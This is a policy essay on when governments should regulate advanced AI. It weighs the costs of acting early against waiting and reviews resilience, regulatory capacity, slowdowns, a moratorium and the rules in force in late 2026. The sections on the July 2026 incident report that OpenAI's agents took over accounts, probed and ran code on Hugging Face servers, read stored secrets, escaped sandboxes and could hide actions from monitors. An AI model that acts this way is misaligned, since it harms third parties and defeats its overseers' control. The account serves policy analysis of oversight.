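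Both sides of the AI debate can claim support from Arrow and Fisher. People who want early rules compare AI's harms to the loss of the cleared forest. Their opponents can answer that money spent obeying a needless rule can't be recovered either. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), the economist Robert Pindyck pointed out that environmental policy involves both kinds of irreversibility and that they work against each other. A power company that has installed an expensive filter can't recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollutants stay in the environment for a very long time, which is a reason to act early. Which reason is stronger depends on the size of the two losses, so the theory alone can't settle the question.

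To include Pindyck's point in the example, suppose the government could repeal the rule once the danger proved not to be real, saving half the rule's cost. Acting now would then cost 10 if the danger was real and 5 if it wasn't, or 6 on average. Waiting would be better only if a late rule could prevent more than 80 per cent of the harm. Early action is therefore easier to justify when the rule is easy to repeal.

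### Does a distant loss matter less?

Governments usually discount the future, giving a loss less weight the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a loss in twenty years keeps

1 / 1.03²⁰ ≈ 55 per cent

of its weight. This may look like a strong argument for patience about AI, and in the example it does make a difference. Suppose the harm, and the cost of any late rule, would come in twenty years, while the cost of acting now falls today. The table shows how much of the harm a late rule would have to prevent for waiting to be the better choice.

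| Discount rate | Weight of a loss in twenty years | Waiting is better if a late rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | more than 60% |
| 1% | 82% | more than 49% |
| 3% | 55% | more than 20% |
| 5% | 38% | any amount, even nothing |

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting for a late rule that prevents 30 per cent of the harm costs about 8.9, so it becomes cheaper than acting now. But this depends on the harm being 100. If the harm were 200, a late rule would again have to prevent about 60 per cent of it before waiting became cheaper, the same as without discounting. Estimates of the harm from advanced AI differ by far more than a factor of two, so discounting cannot settle when to act. In the original example, preparing remains the cheapest choice at 3 per cent, with a total cost of about 5.3.

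People disagree about the right discount rate. One common reason for discounting money is that people expect to be richer in twenty years, so losing a given sum will hurt them less. This reason doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would leave them poorer. For dangers only months away, such as attacks with the next generation of hacking tools, discounting makes almost no difference.

### Knowing too little, then being able to do too little

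The example has so far assumed that an early rule works perfectly. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why it often would not. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

His example was the motor car. Early in the twentieth century, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. If Parliament had acted on the best evidence of the time, it would have regulated dust but not exhaust fumes or the design of cities. By the time people understood those problems, millions had arranged their lives around driving.

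If an early rule prevents only a share *e* of the harm, the expected cost of acting now rises to

10 + 0.2 × 100 × (1 − *e*)

When *e* is 0.5, acting now costs 20, the same as doing nothing. An early rule that costs 10 must prevent more than 70 per cent of the harm to be better than waiting for a late rule that prevents 30 per cent. So the fourth premise of the slow-change argument can be right even when the danger is serious, because a bad rule costs as much as a good one and leaves most of the danger in place.

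Collingridge still thought governments should act. Because people can't foresee a technology's effects, he wanted governments to favour technologies and decisions that are easy to correct, and to limit the harm from mistakes. In the example, he would put less effort into guessing the right early rule and more into raising *f*.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes a similar "evidence dilemma". Measures that governments take on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to prevent the harm. The problem differs from Collingridge's in its speed. Cars took decades to reshape cities, which left time to watch it happen, whereas AI can gain a dangerous ability from one model to the next. To ease the dilemma, the report suggests early warning systems that trigger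 particular measures when evidence of a risk appears, and requirements that developers show a model is safe before they release it.

### Should a promising technology spread more slowly?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models how quickly society should adopt a technology that might prove dangerous. Acemoglu also made the low estimate of AI's economic effect cited earlier.

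In the model, firms in many sectors choose between an old technology and a new one whose productivity grows faster. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology can cause a disaster, but people become more confident that it is safe the longer it goes without one. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The damage is larger where the new technology is more productive, on the assumption that a more powerful tool can do more harm.

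Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. They also find that if the possible damage is large enough, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Faster improvement makes the technology more valuable in the future, but it also increases the damage if something goes wrong, so learning about the danger before too many sectors depend on the technology matters more. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because they receive the gains but bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on the technology helps but is generally not enough, since the danger differs between sectors.

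Much depends on how people learn in the model. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that the technology is safe or that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year. After ten years without a disaster, they should put the chance that it is dangerous at

(0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 26 per cent

This is reasonable for a technology whose dangers stay the same. But developers replace AI models every few months, and ten years without a disaster from weak models would be little evidence that a much stronger one is safe. The calculation also assumes that a dangerous technology would cause disasters often enough for their absence to be evidence of safety. In practice, a country that adopts AI slowly may also worry that a rival will adopt it faster, a problem that a model with a single planner leaves out.

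The model is still an answer to one common argument for patience, because it shows that society may need to restrain a technology before its large effects arrive. It also offers some reassurance to people who want slow change. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that most organisations adopt AI slowly anyway, hospitals and courts may already be close to the cautious path. AI laboratories are much less likely to be close to it, because companies there adopt their own new models at once.

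### Who has to produce the evidence?

People who want to wait usually say they are waiting for evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of the information about what their models do, and they have little reason to publish the parts that embarrass them. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the technical decisions that caused it, which could have helped other developers.

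Companies may avoid writing down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns engineers not to describe a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use the emails in court. The evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights, which encouraged engineers to neglect warnings, and then broke apart on its tenth.

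Casper and colleagues base their remedy on the difference between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, as a ban on an ingredient limits food companies. Process rules govern how developers do it, for example by requiring them to document and report certain things, as food companies must on nutrition labels. The researchers accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. In February 2025 they listed 15 process measures and judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States only one.

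They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's tactics. They ask readers to guess which of three quotations comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, which from a sceptic about climate change in 1990, and which from members of Congress opposing California's AI safety bill in 2024. The three sound alike, but people who are right to ask for more evidence would use much the same words. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was asking for more proof when strong evidence already existed. In 2024 there was no comparable evidence for catastrophic harm from AI.

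Casper and colleagues have a better point about conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 academics who signed a well-known 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had ties to technology companies, which the article did not disclose. One was a vice-president of AI research at Meta. Readers should have known about these ties, even though they don't show that the argument was wrong.

Process rules have real drawbacks, contrary to the claim that they have almost none. Paperwork costs a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and companies may become more careful about what they look for if they have to document it. Officials can also collect reports that nobody has time to read. Still, these drawbacks are small compared with the harm of banning a useful product by mistake, so process rules need much less evidence to justify them.

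There is now more agreement on this than the quarrel suggests. When Governor Newsom vetoed the Californian bill, he said that rules must rest on empirical evidence. The experts he then asked to study the question, Bommasani and colleagues, count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harms, because the science of testing AI is too immature to supply the kind of trials medicine relies on. They also recommend policies that generate evidence. Bommasani had been the first signatory of the 2024 call that Casper and colleagues criticised.

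### Ten weeks of warnings

Waiting makes sense only if warnings come before the harm and somebody acts on them. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of both conditions because much of the sequence of events is now public.

Some of the warnings came from OpenAI's own staff. Months before the attack, two employees emailed senior executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times investigation, republished by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said no extra security followed. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes all security concerns seriously.

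The agents' own activity gave further warnings. On 13 May, agents took over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that researchers who studied the files thought the agents were looking for a way in, but there was no evidence that they found one then. OpenAI missed the probing at the time, and Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered it in September.

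About two weeks later, a team inside OpenAI saw one agent using the unauthorised message board and others reaching the internet without permission (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). The agents overloaded the software service that hosted the board, and the service broke down. OpenAI's security staff investigated the failure and restricted the service, but did not yet understand the problem's scale, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. When the alert of 27 June followed, staff let the test continue. On 21 July, nearly ten weeks after the first probing, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

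By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Sabin also reports that they read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including login details for the tool meant to detect intruders. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

Hindsight makes such signals look clearer than they were. Monitoring tools raise false alarms, and a company that stopped a test for every one would get little testing done. But by 27 June the staff had already traced the alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, and a pause of a few days would have done little harm. The warnings came in time, and the failure arose partly because nobody connected them and partly because stopping a test seemed to need a better reason than continuing it.

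### What OpenAI changed, and what went wrong again

OpenAI responded quickly by government standards after 21 July. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published four weeks later, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and extended its monitoring, which had not covered all training and testing with tools.

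OpenAI also changed what staff do when they are unsure whether an alarm is real. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the staff on duty on 27 June would have had to justify continuing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, a kind of figure AI companies rarely publish.

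Within weeks of the disclosure, Anthropic and Meta both announced that their models had attacked real systems during tests, and DT Next reports that Google did the same. The companies had not known about these attacks when they happened. One company's admission led others to find problems of their own, which is how learning from mistakes should work, but several warnings had already gone unnoticed across the industry.

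The repairs soon failed. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause it had teams of agents try to escape its improved test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the faults they had used and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access. It said it had found no easy way for the agents to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

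Outsiders could not fully confirm this. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, reported that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders made them public.

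At the end of September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within its instructions and permissions, or at telling users accurately what it had done. OpenAI found these problems before release and acted on them, at some commercial cost.

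The delay lasted about seven weeks. On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, promoting its skill at professional work and its lower cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. That may have been long enough to correct the faults, but the timing also suggests that the pressure to release remained strong.

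By late November the response had spread beyond repairs at one company, though it was still mostly voluntary. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, describes a test Anthropic published of whether agents try to escape from 26 different sandboxes. OpenAI released data on how quickly its models improve in early training and suggested that the industry use this measure to pace development. Four months after the attack, American senators were calling for action on AI.

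This record gives the third premise of the slow-change argument real but limited support. OpenAI did learn from its mistake, and the next serious escape led to a faster and broader halt. But conditions for learning were unusually favourable, because the harm was visible and limited, and one company was clearly responsible and could stop its own training without asking anyone. Even so, OpenAI missed or dismissed warnings for ten weeks and needed a second accident to find further holes. A harm that builds up slowly across thousands of firms would be harder to notice, and no single company could stop it. On the other hand, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, told the Times that the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, with its poor security and careless training, although he didn't think other companies were much better.

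### Making a warning count

The worked example assumed that a warning always comes and that the government always acts on it. Suppose instead that this happens only half the time, and that otherwise the full harm follows. Preparation then costs

2 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 100) = 15

which is worse than the 10 that acting now would cost. In this example, preparing and waiting beats acting now only if warnings work more than six times out of seven. OpenAI's record in the ten weeks before its disclosure was far below that. So money spent on preparation can be largely wasted if nobody has decided in advance what a warning would oblige them to do.

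OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such decision. A legislature could make a similar commitment by passing a law now that takes effect only when some condition is met. LawAI (2026), the institute where Winter and Bullock work, suggests this as a bargain between people who want to regulate AI and people who think it is too soon. The supporters agree to wait, and in return the opponents commit to accepting a rule later. Without that commitment, the supporters have good reason to suspect that "not yet" means "never", so they press for whatever rule they can get today.

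LawAI proposes that a rule take effect only once AI can do the work of complying cheaply. In its example, a ban on exporting models with certain dangerous abilities would come into force one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated system can identify such models. The system's false positive and false negative rates could each be no more than 1 per cent, and checking a model could cost no more than $10,000, which small companies could afford. AI capable of this would presumably be quite advanced, so the rule would take effect at about the time it was needed.

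This works best for dangers that grow along with AI's general abilities. It could come too late for a danger that appears earlier, such as a model that is good at hacking before any tool can reliably recognise one. Another weakness, which LawAI concedes, is that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding for years. That would repeat in law what happened at OpenAI on 27 June. Legislators could guard against this by setting a deadline for the Secretary's decision and having the rule take effect automatically if the deadline is missed.

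## What acting now could consist of

People who want action on AI now may still disagree about what to do, with proposals ranging from better software in hospitals to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Most proposals fall into four groups. Resilience measures reduce the harm when a danger arrives. Building regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, information and legal powers a government needs to regulate AI well, lets later rules take effect sooner. Slowing development gives more time to get protections working, and prohibition aims to make those protections unnecessary. Other people think governments should do less than any of this.

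### Making harm easier to withstand

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor propose ways to build resilience. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to have AI-assisted "red-teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Technology companies already do this with AI's help. They also want more organisations to offer bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. They propose better screening of synthetic biology orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. Trusted experts would also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps.

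Such defences do not all fail together. Suppose screening, tracking and the practical difficulty of laboratory work each stop half of the attackers who reach them, so that one in eight gets through. If a new AI model removes the practical difficulty, one in four gets through. Now suppose society relies only on keeping capable models away from the public, and this also stops seven attackers in eight. Once somebody publishes an equally capable model, all eight get through. This example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor call non-proliferation, the attempt to keep a capability from spreading, brittle. Real defences are less independent than those in the example, because a skilled attacker is better at getting past all of them.

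Resilience is worth having even if change is slow, because criminals already attack hospitals and a biological attack does not require AI. If change is fast, resilience still helps, but slow-moving defenders such as hospitals will get much of it late. Resilience does little to stop an AI system from deceiving its developers, although it does make companies harder for a runaway agent to break into.

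Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments' work on resilience has been "underwhelming". Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to work together, and thousands of local organisations to take part. They think decades of accumulated procedure and veto points have left the American government bad at this. Restricting AI companies is more tempting, because the president can do it alone and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. Their explanation is convincing, but it also means that resilience will take a long time to put in place, so the United States needs to start early even if AI's transformation takes decades.

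### What makes an intervention extraordinary?

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with "extraordinary" interventions, which they think need a much stronger justification. They describe three marks of such an intervention:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that people expect but nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal misuses.
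- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it should need. They rank voluntary testing before release low on this scale and call American controls on chip exports modest. A licensing system that let officials decide which models companies may publish would rank much higher.

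Their main fear is that efforts to stop AI from spreading would escalate. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI, where rivals can catch up within months. A government determined to stop the spread would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

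That request is fair, but their own history doesn't show that controls always escalate. American restrictions on encryption shrank. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a version that covered only people who knowingly helped a crime.

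The marks also suit misuse better than accidents. When a criminal misuses a model, restricting the model's developer burdens someone other than the criminal. But OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, so a law requiring OpenAI to isolate them would burden the company responsible. The harm is also no longer hypothetical, so if a legislature passed that law in the usual way, it would have none of the three marks. By contrast, compulsory screening of synthetic biology orders, which Narayanan and Kapoor support, would burden honest sellers and customers a little. Their test is useful for judging a particular measure, but it doesn't neatly separate resilience from regulation of AI companies.

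### Building the capacity to regulate later

Winter and Bullock call their strategy of preparing now and regulating later "radical optionality". It has four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, or how best to get its benefits and limit its risks.
3. A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
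4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years.

The first assumption doesn't require transformative AI to be likely within ten years, so someone who shares Ord's median of 2038 can accept it. The fourth matters most for urgency because it supplies the lead time.

Many of the measures Winter and Bullock recommend are ways to collect information. Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive matters privately to a government office, and independent auditors would check whether the companies follow their own plans. The Biden administration proposed a rule requiring this kind of private reporting. Winter and Bullock estimate that it would have obliged about five companies to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the basic idea, but the government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

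Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Britain gives AISI roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and LawAI notes that Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own AI security institute. But private employers can pay many times a government salary, so Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of outside experts the American government could call on in an emergency. They also want protection for whistleblowers and stronger security at AI companies to keep foreign governments from stealing the most capable models.

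One proposal is to write flexible definitions into AI laws. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. The legislature would have had to pass a new law to change the threshold, whereas an agency could have updated it much faster.

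The word "radical" refers to the effort. Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money and political capital on such preparation. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted could be worth its cost a thousand times over, but this depends on how much the measure achieves when it works. Suppose one costs $1 billion, has a 5 per cent chance of working and, if it works, lowers the chance of a $10 trillion loss by one percentage point:

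0.05 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $5 billion

The measure is worth five times its cost. If it lowers the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth half its cost. So preparation can easily be a good investment, but "almost unlimited" is too strong, and some measures will be worth less than they cost.

Critics worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock concede the danger but point out that their recommended measures mostly give officials information and staff, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also do not recommend wider emergency powers. In their view, the administration was abusing such powers to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract dispute with the Department of War. They suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

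Political control of the agencies is a harder problem. Bullock (2026) summarised the strategy in July, a week after the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. A reader replied that the ruling would make it very difficult to build an expert staff there. The objection is good because expertise takes years to gather and a new president could now dismiss the agency's leaders. But it applies to every policy that needs a competent agency, including most forms of resilience.

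Another criticism is that private regulators could do the work better. In some proposals, they would hold government licences and compete for AI companies' business. Winter and Bullock welcome the idea, but an office that licenses private regulators must itself be able to tell good ones from bad.

Winter and Bullock accept that most of this preparation will be redundant if AI progress stalls. The main loss in that case will be taxpayers' money. If transformative AI arrives in two or three years, the new institutions will be only partly ready. The strategy therefore best suits arrival in the 2030s, when there is enough time to build capacity and a good chance of needing it.

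### Slowing development

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, opens by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello. If institutions cannot move much faster, AI development could be slowed instead. Amodei proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

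Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment. Evaluators can find problems that a company would rather overlook, but their presence doesn't by itself slow development. The other two steps would do that, and no company can take them alone.

Even a moderate slowdown could make a large difference to what governments can do in time. Suppose AI will become dangerous in two years at its present speed, and passing a law against the danger takes three, so the law will be a year late. If developers slow down by a third, the danger takes three years to arrive and the law is just in time. If they halve their speed, the law is a year early. This works only if legislators use the extra time, and they may feel less pressure to act once the danger is further away.

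Competition makes a slowdown hard to keep up. Each company would like the others to slow down while it continues, and a company that suspects its rivals of cheating has a reason to cheat first. OpenAI's pauses show that a company can stop by itself for days or weeks, but one that stopped for a year could lose its position. An agreement between rivals to limit their progress might also break competition law unless the government allowed it. Winter and Bullock want legal protection for companies that share safety information with one another, and an agreement on speed would probably need much more protection.

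Slowing AI development now would delay useful products and add little safety if transformative AI is decades away. But it would be the most effective measure if transformative AI is one or two years away, because the extra time would make every other protection easier to finish.

The September proposal is also relevant to a criticism Hashim made in Transformer. He argued that Amodei's earlier plan, which called for transparency laws first and binding rules later, did not fit Amodei's own timeline. He also thought Anthropic should be building political support for stronger rules, accused it of having watered down bills in the past, and said that mild proposals make it easy to dismiss Amodei's warnings as hype.

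Amodei argued in his defence that legislators who regulate too precisely too early may produce "safety theater" that is hard to undo. Hashim is right about the timetable, but a short deadline doesn't make good rules easier to write. A slowdown would ease the conflict by giving Amodei's sequence of laws more time. But international cooperation could easily take as long as the laws, so the September plan also has a timing problem unless the companies slow down first.

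### A moratorium on superintelligence

Ord would go further and prohibit superintelligence until humanity has good reason to build it. He prefers the word "moratorium" to "pause" because development normally resumes after a pause, whereas somebody has to make the case for lifting a moratorium. One of his reasons is safety, since even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction means about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. The other is legitimacy, because a few companies would be imposing this risk on billions of people who have hardly considered it.

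He hasn't settled what the limit should apply to. It could cap AI's capabilities, how much they may improve each year, or the computing power that companies use to automate AI research. The choice largely determines how much people would have to give up. If superintelligence is decades away, a ban on superintelligence alone would forbid almost nothing that anyone could build today. But a badly drawn limit could prohibit ordinary, useful systems. The Intelligence Curse, which argues for defensive technology instead, objects to a proposal from the campaign group PauseAI under which a global authority would decide when anyone could train a model with more than a billion parameters. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was already larger than that.

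Ord also lists ways a moratorium could backfire. It could provoke a public backlash. Many developers could gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race as soon as it was lifted. Chips could also accumulate. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, computing power would grow eightfold during a three-year moratorium, and progress could jump when it ended. Extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment would reduce this danger. But a long moratorium might become easier to maintain, because it could come to seem normal and discourage investment in what it forbids.

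Those few equipment makers are also a partial counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI has no physical bottleneck. The two sides have different goals. Controlling chips might stop a company or government from training a far larger model, though it cannot stop a criminal from running one that is already public.

A moratorium would require the United States and China to reach an agreement and verify each other's compliance. Ord thinks people give up on such an agreement too quickly. During the Cold War, the two superpowers sawed surplus bombers in half and left the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. The United States and China could destroy equal numbers of chips in a similar way. The comparison is encouraging, though a change in what a data centre is computing is much harder to see from the air than a bomber.

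The political obstacles are large. In April 2026 Winter and Bullock wrote that a treaty banning frontier AI had no realistic chance in the near future, and they thought it a bad idea anyway. Ord replies to such doubts that the danger will become less abstract as AI improves, because leaders will be able to see what it can do and will want to protect their own families and countries. But he warns that if AI sharply accelerates its own development, society could miss the smaller accidents that would have prompted a response. His hopes for an agreement therefore depend on fairly gradual progress. If superintelligence is only a year or two away, a treaty would probably come too late unless a slowdown bought time to negotiate it.

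### The case for doing less

Some people think governments should mostly leave AI alone. Winter and Bullock name Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, as a leading advocate of "permissionless innovation", in which companies may build what they like without asking permission. Governments would enforce existing laws and help the industry set voluntary standards. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this view. Winter and Bullock reject Thierer's conclusion, but they accept that overregulation arguably made nuclear energy too expensive, and that the resulting air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

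They answer that nobody would apply the same principle to nuclear weapons. They suspect that people who want no new AI rules assume, without saying so, that AI will never become that powerful. This seems mostly right, but Thierer's position remains strong for ordinary products, where a bad outcome is visible and a court can award damages.

Institutions can also adapt without a plan. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that Karl Marx expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis, and that he was wrong partly because democratic governments built welfare states, whose details nobody could have predicted. That unpredictability is a good reason to distrust detailed blueprints for a world with transformative AI. But Britain had water-powered cotton mills in the 1770s and did not introduce national insurance until 1911. A society that adapts that slowly would fare badly if AI brought changes of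 that size within a decade.

The Trump administration also prefers to leave most decisions to the companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that large companies could use safety concerns to obtain rules that keep out smaller rivals, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But he has also opened an investigation of leading AI companies under existing consumer law.

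The White House has also discouraged states from acting. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill, written by a Republican, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Transparency requirements are among the mildest forms of regulation, so the White House was opposing far more than premature or detailed rules.

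The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is mostly a growth forecast based on the group's own assumptions.

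Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. A company can delay a model on its own, and it knows that model better than any official does. But the public then depends on every leading company noticing problems and being willing to delay. OpenAI missed or dismissed warnings for ten weeks in 2026, which suggests that this is a lot to expect.

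Doing less works best if change is slow and harms are easy to see and repair. It has the fewest downsides of any approach if AI turns out to be harmless. If change is fast, doing less leaves governments with little information, few experts and a strong temptation to do something drastic.

### What is in force

By early December 2026, most of the rules aimed at advanced AI concerned information and internal controls:

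| Measure | Status | Closest group |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Regulatory capacity |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Regulatory capacity |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | In force | Regulatory capacity |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | None; closer to ordinary product safety |
| US testing of models before release | Voluntary | Regulatory capacity |
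| White House accord | Voluntary, with its first deadlines on 31 December | Regulatory capacity, though run by the companies |

The RAISE Act, like SB 53, mainly requires transparency. SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. An engineer who came across a danger by chance would have to rely on more general laws.

The European Union requires more. Under the code of practice that puts the AI Act's duties into effect, a developer must write a detailed safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and must sometimes send these to the European AI Office. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The rules on serious incidents may still leave a gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that, under official guidelines, a "serious cybersecurity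 breach" covers breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure. That wording does not obviously include an attack by a company's AI agents on somebody else's servers, although the code tells readers to interpret it in light of its purpose.

Six technology companies signed the White House accord on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and make a committee of each company's board responsible for correcting faults. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord fits on one page. It has no formal means of enforcement, and President Trump called it "morally binding".

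The accord's main advantage is speed. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire auditors by the end of the month and set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. That is about four months after they signed, compared with nearly three years for SB 53. But the auditors are due a month before the standards, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI has called companies' voluntary reports insufficient and wants compulsory incident reports with a power to investigate.

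A state can reverse an early AI rule. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires companies to give notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original law, and that a privacy group says the new one lacks many important safety and testing requirements.

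Congress may act next. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November, and that more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, covers transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors are rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws. It applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a fixed threshold that could become outdated, as SB 1047's would have.

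No measure in force slows AI development, prohibits superintelligence, or makes hospitals harder to attack. Governments have mostly chosen the least demanding kind of preparation. That is a sensible place to start if transformative AI is ten years away, but it leaves nearly all the work still to do if it is two years away.

### Which measures are urgent, and on what assumptions

Apart from the figures for transparency laws and the White House accord, the lead times in this table are rough estimates.

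| Measure | Lead time | How easy is it to reverse? | Urgent if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security for hospitals, schools and power grids | 2–5 years | Easy, but few would want to | Attackers can soon get capable models, however slowly the economy changes |
| Screening of synthetic biology orders | 1–3 years | Easy | AI keeps lowering the skill that an attack requires |
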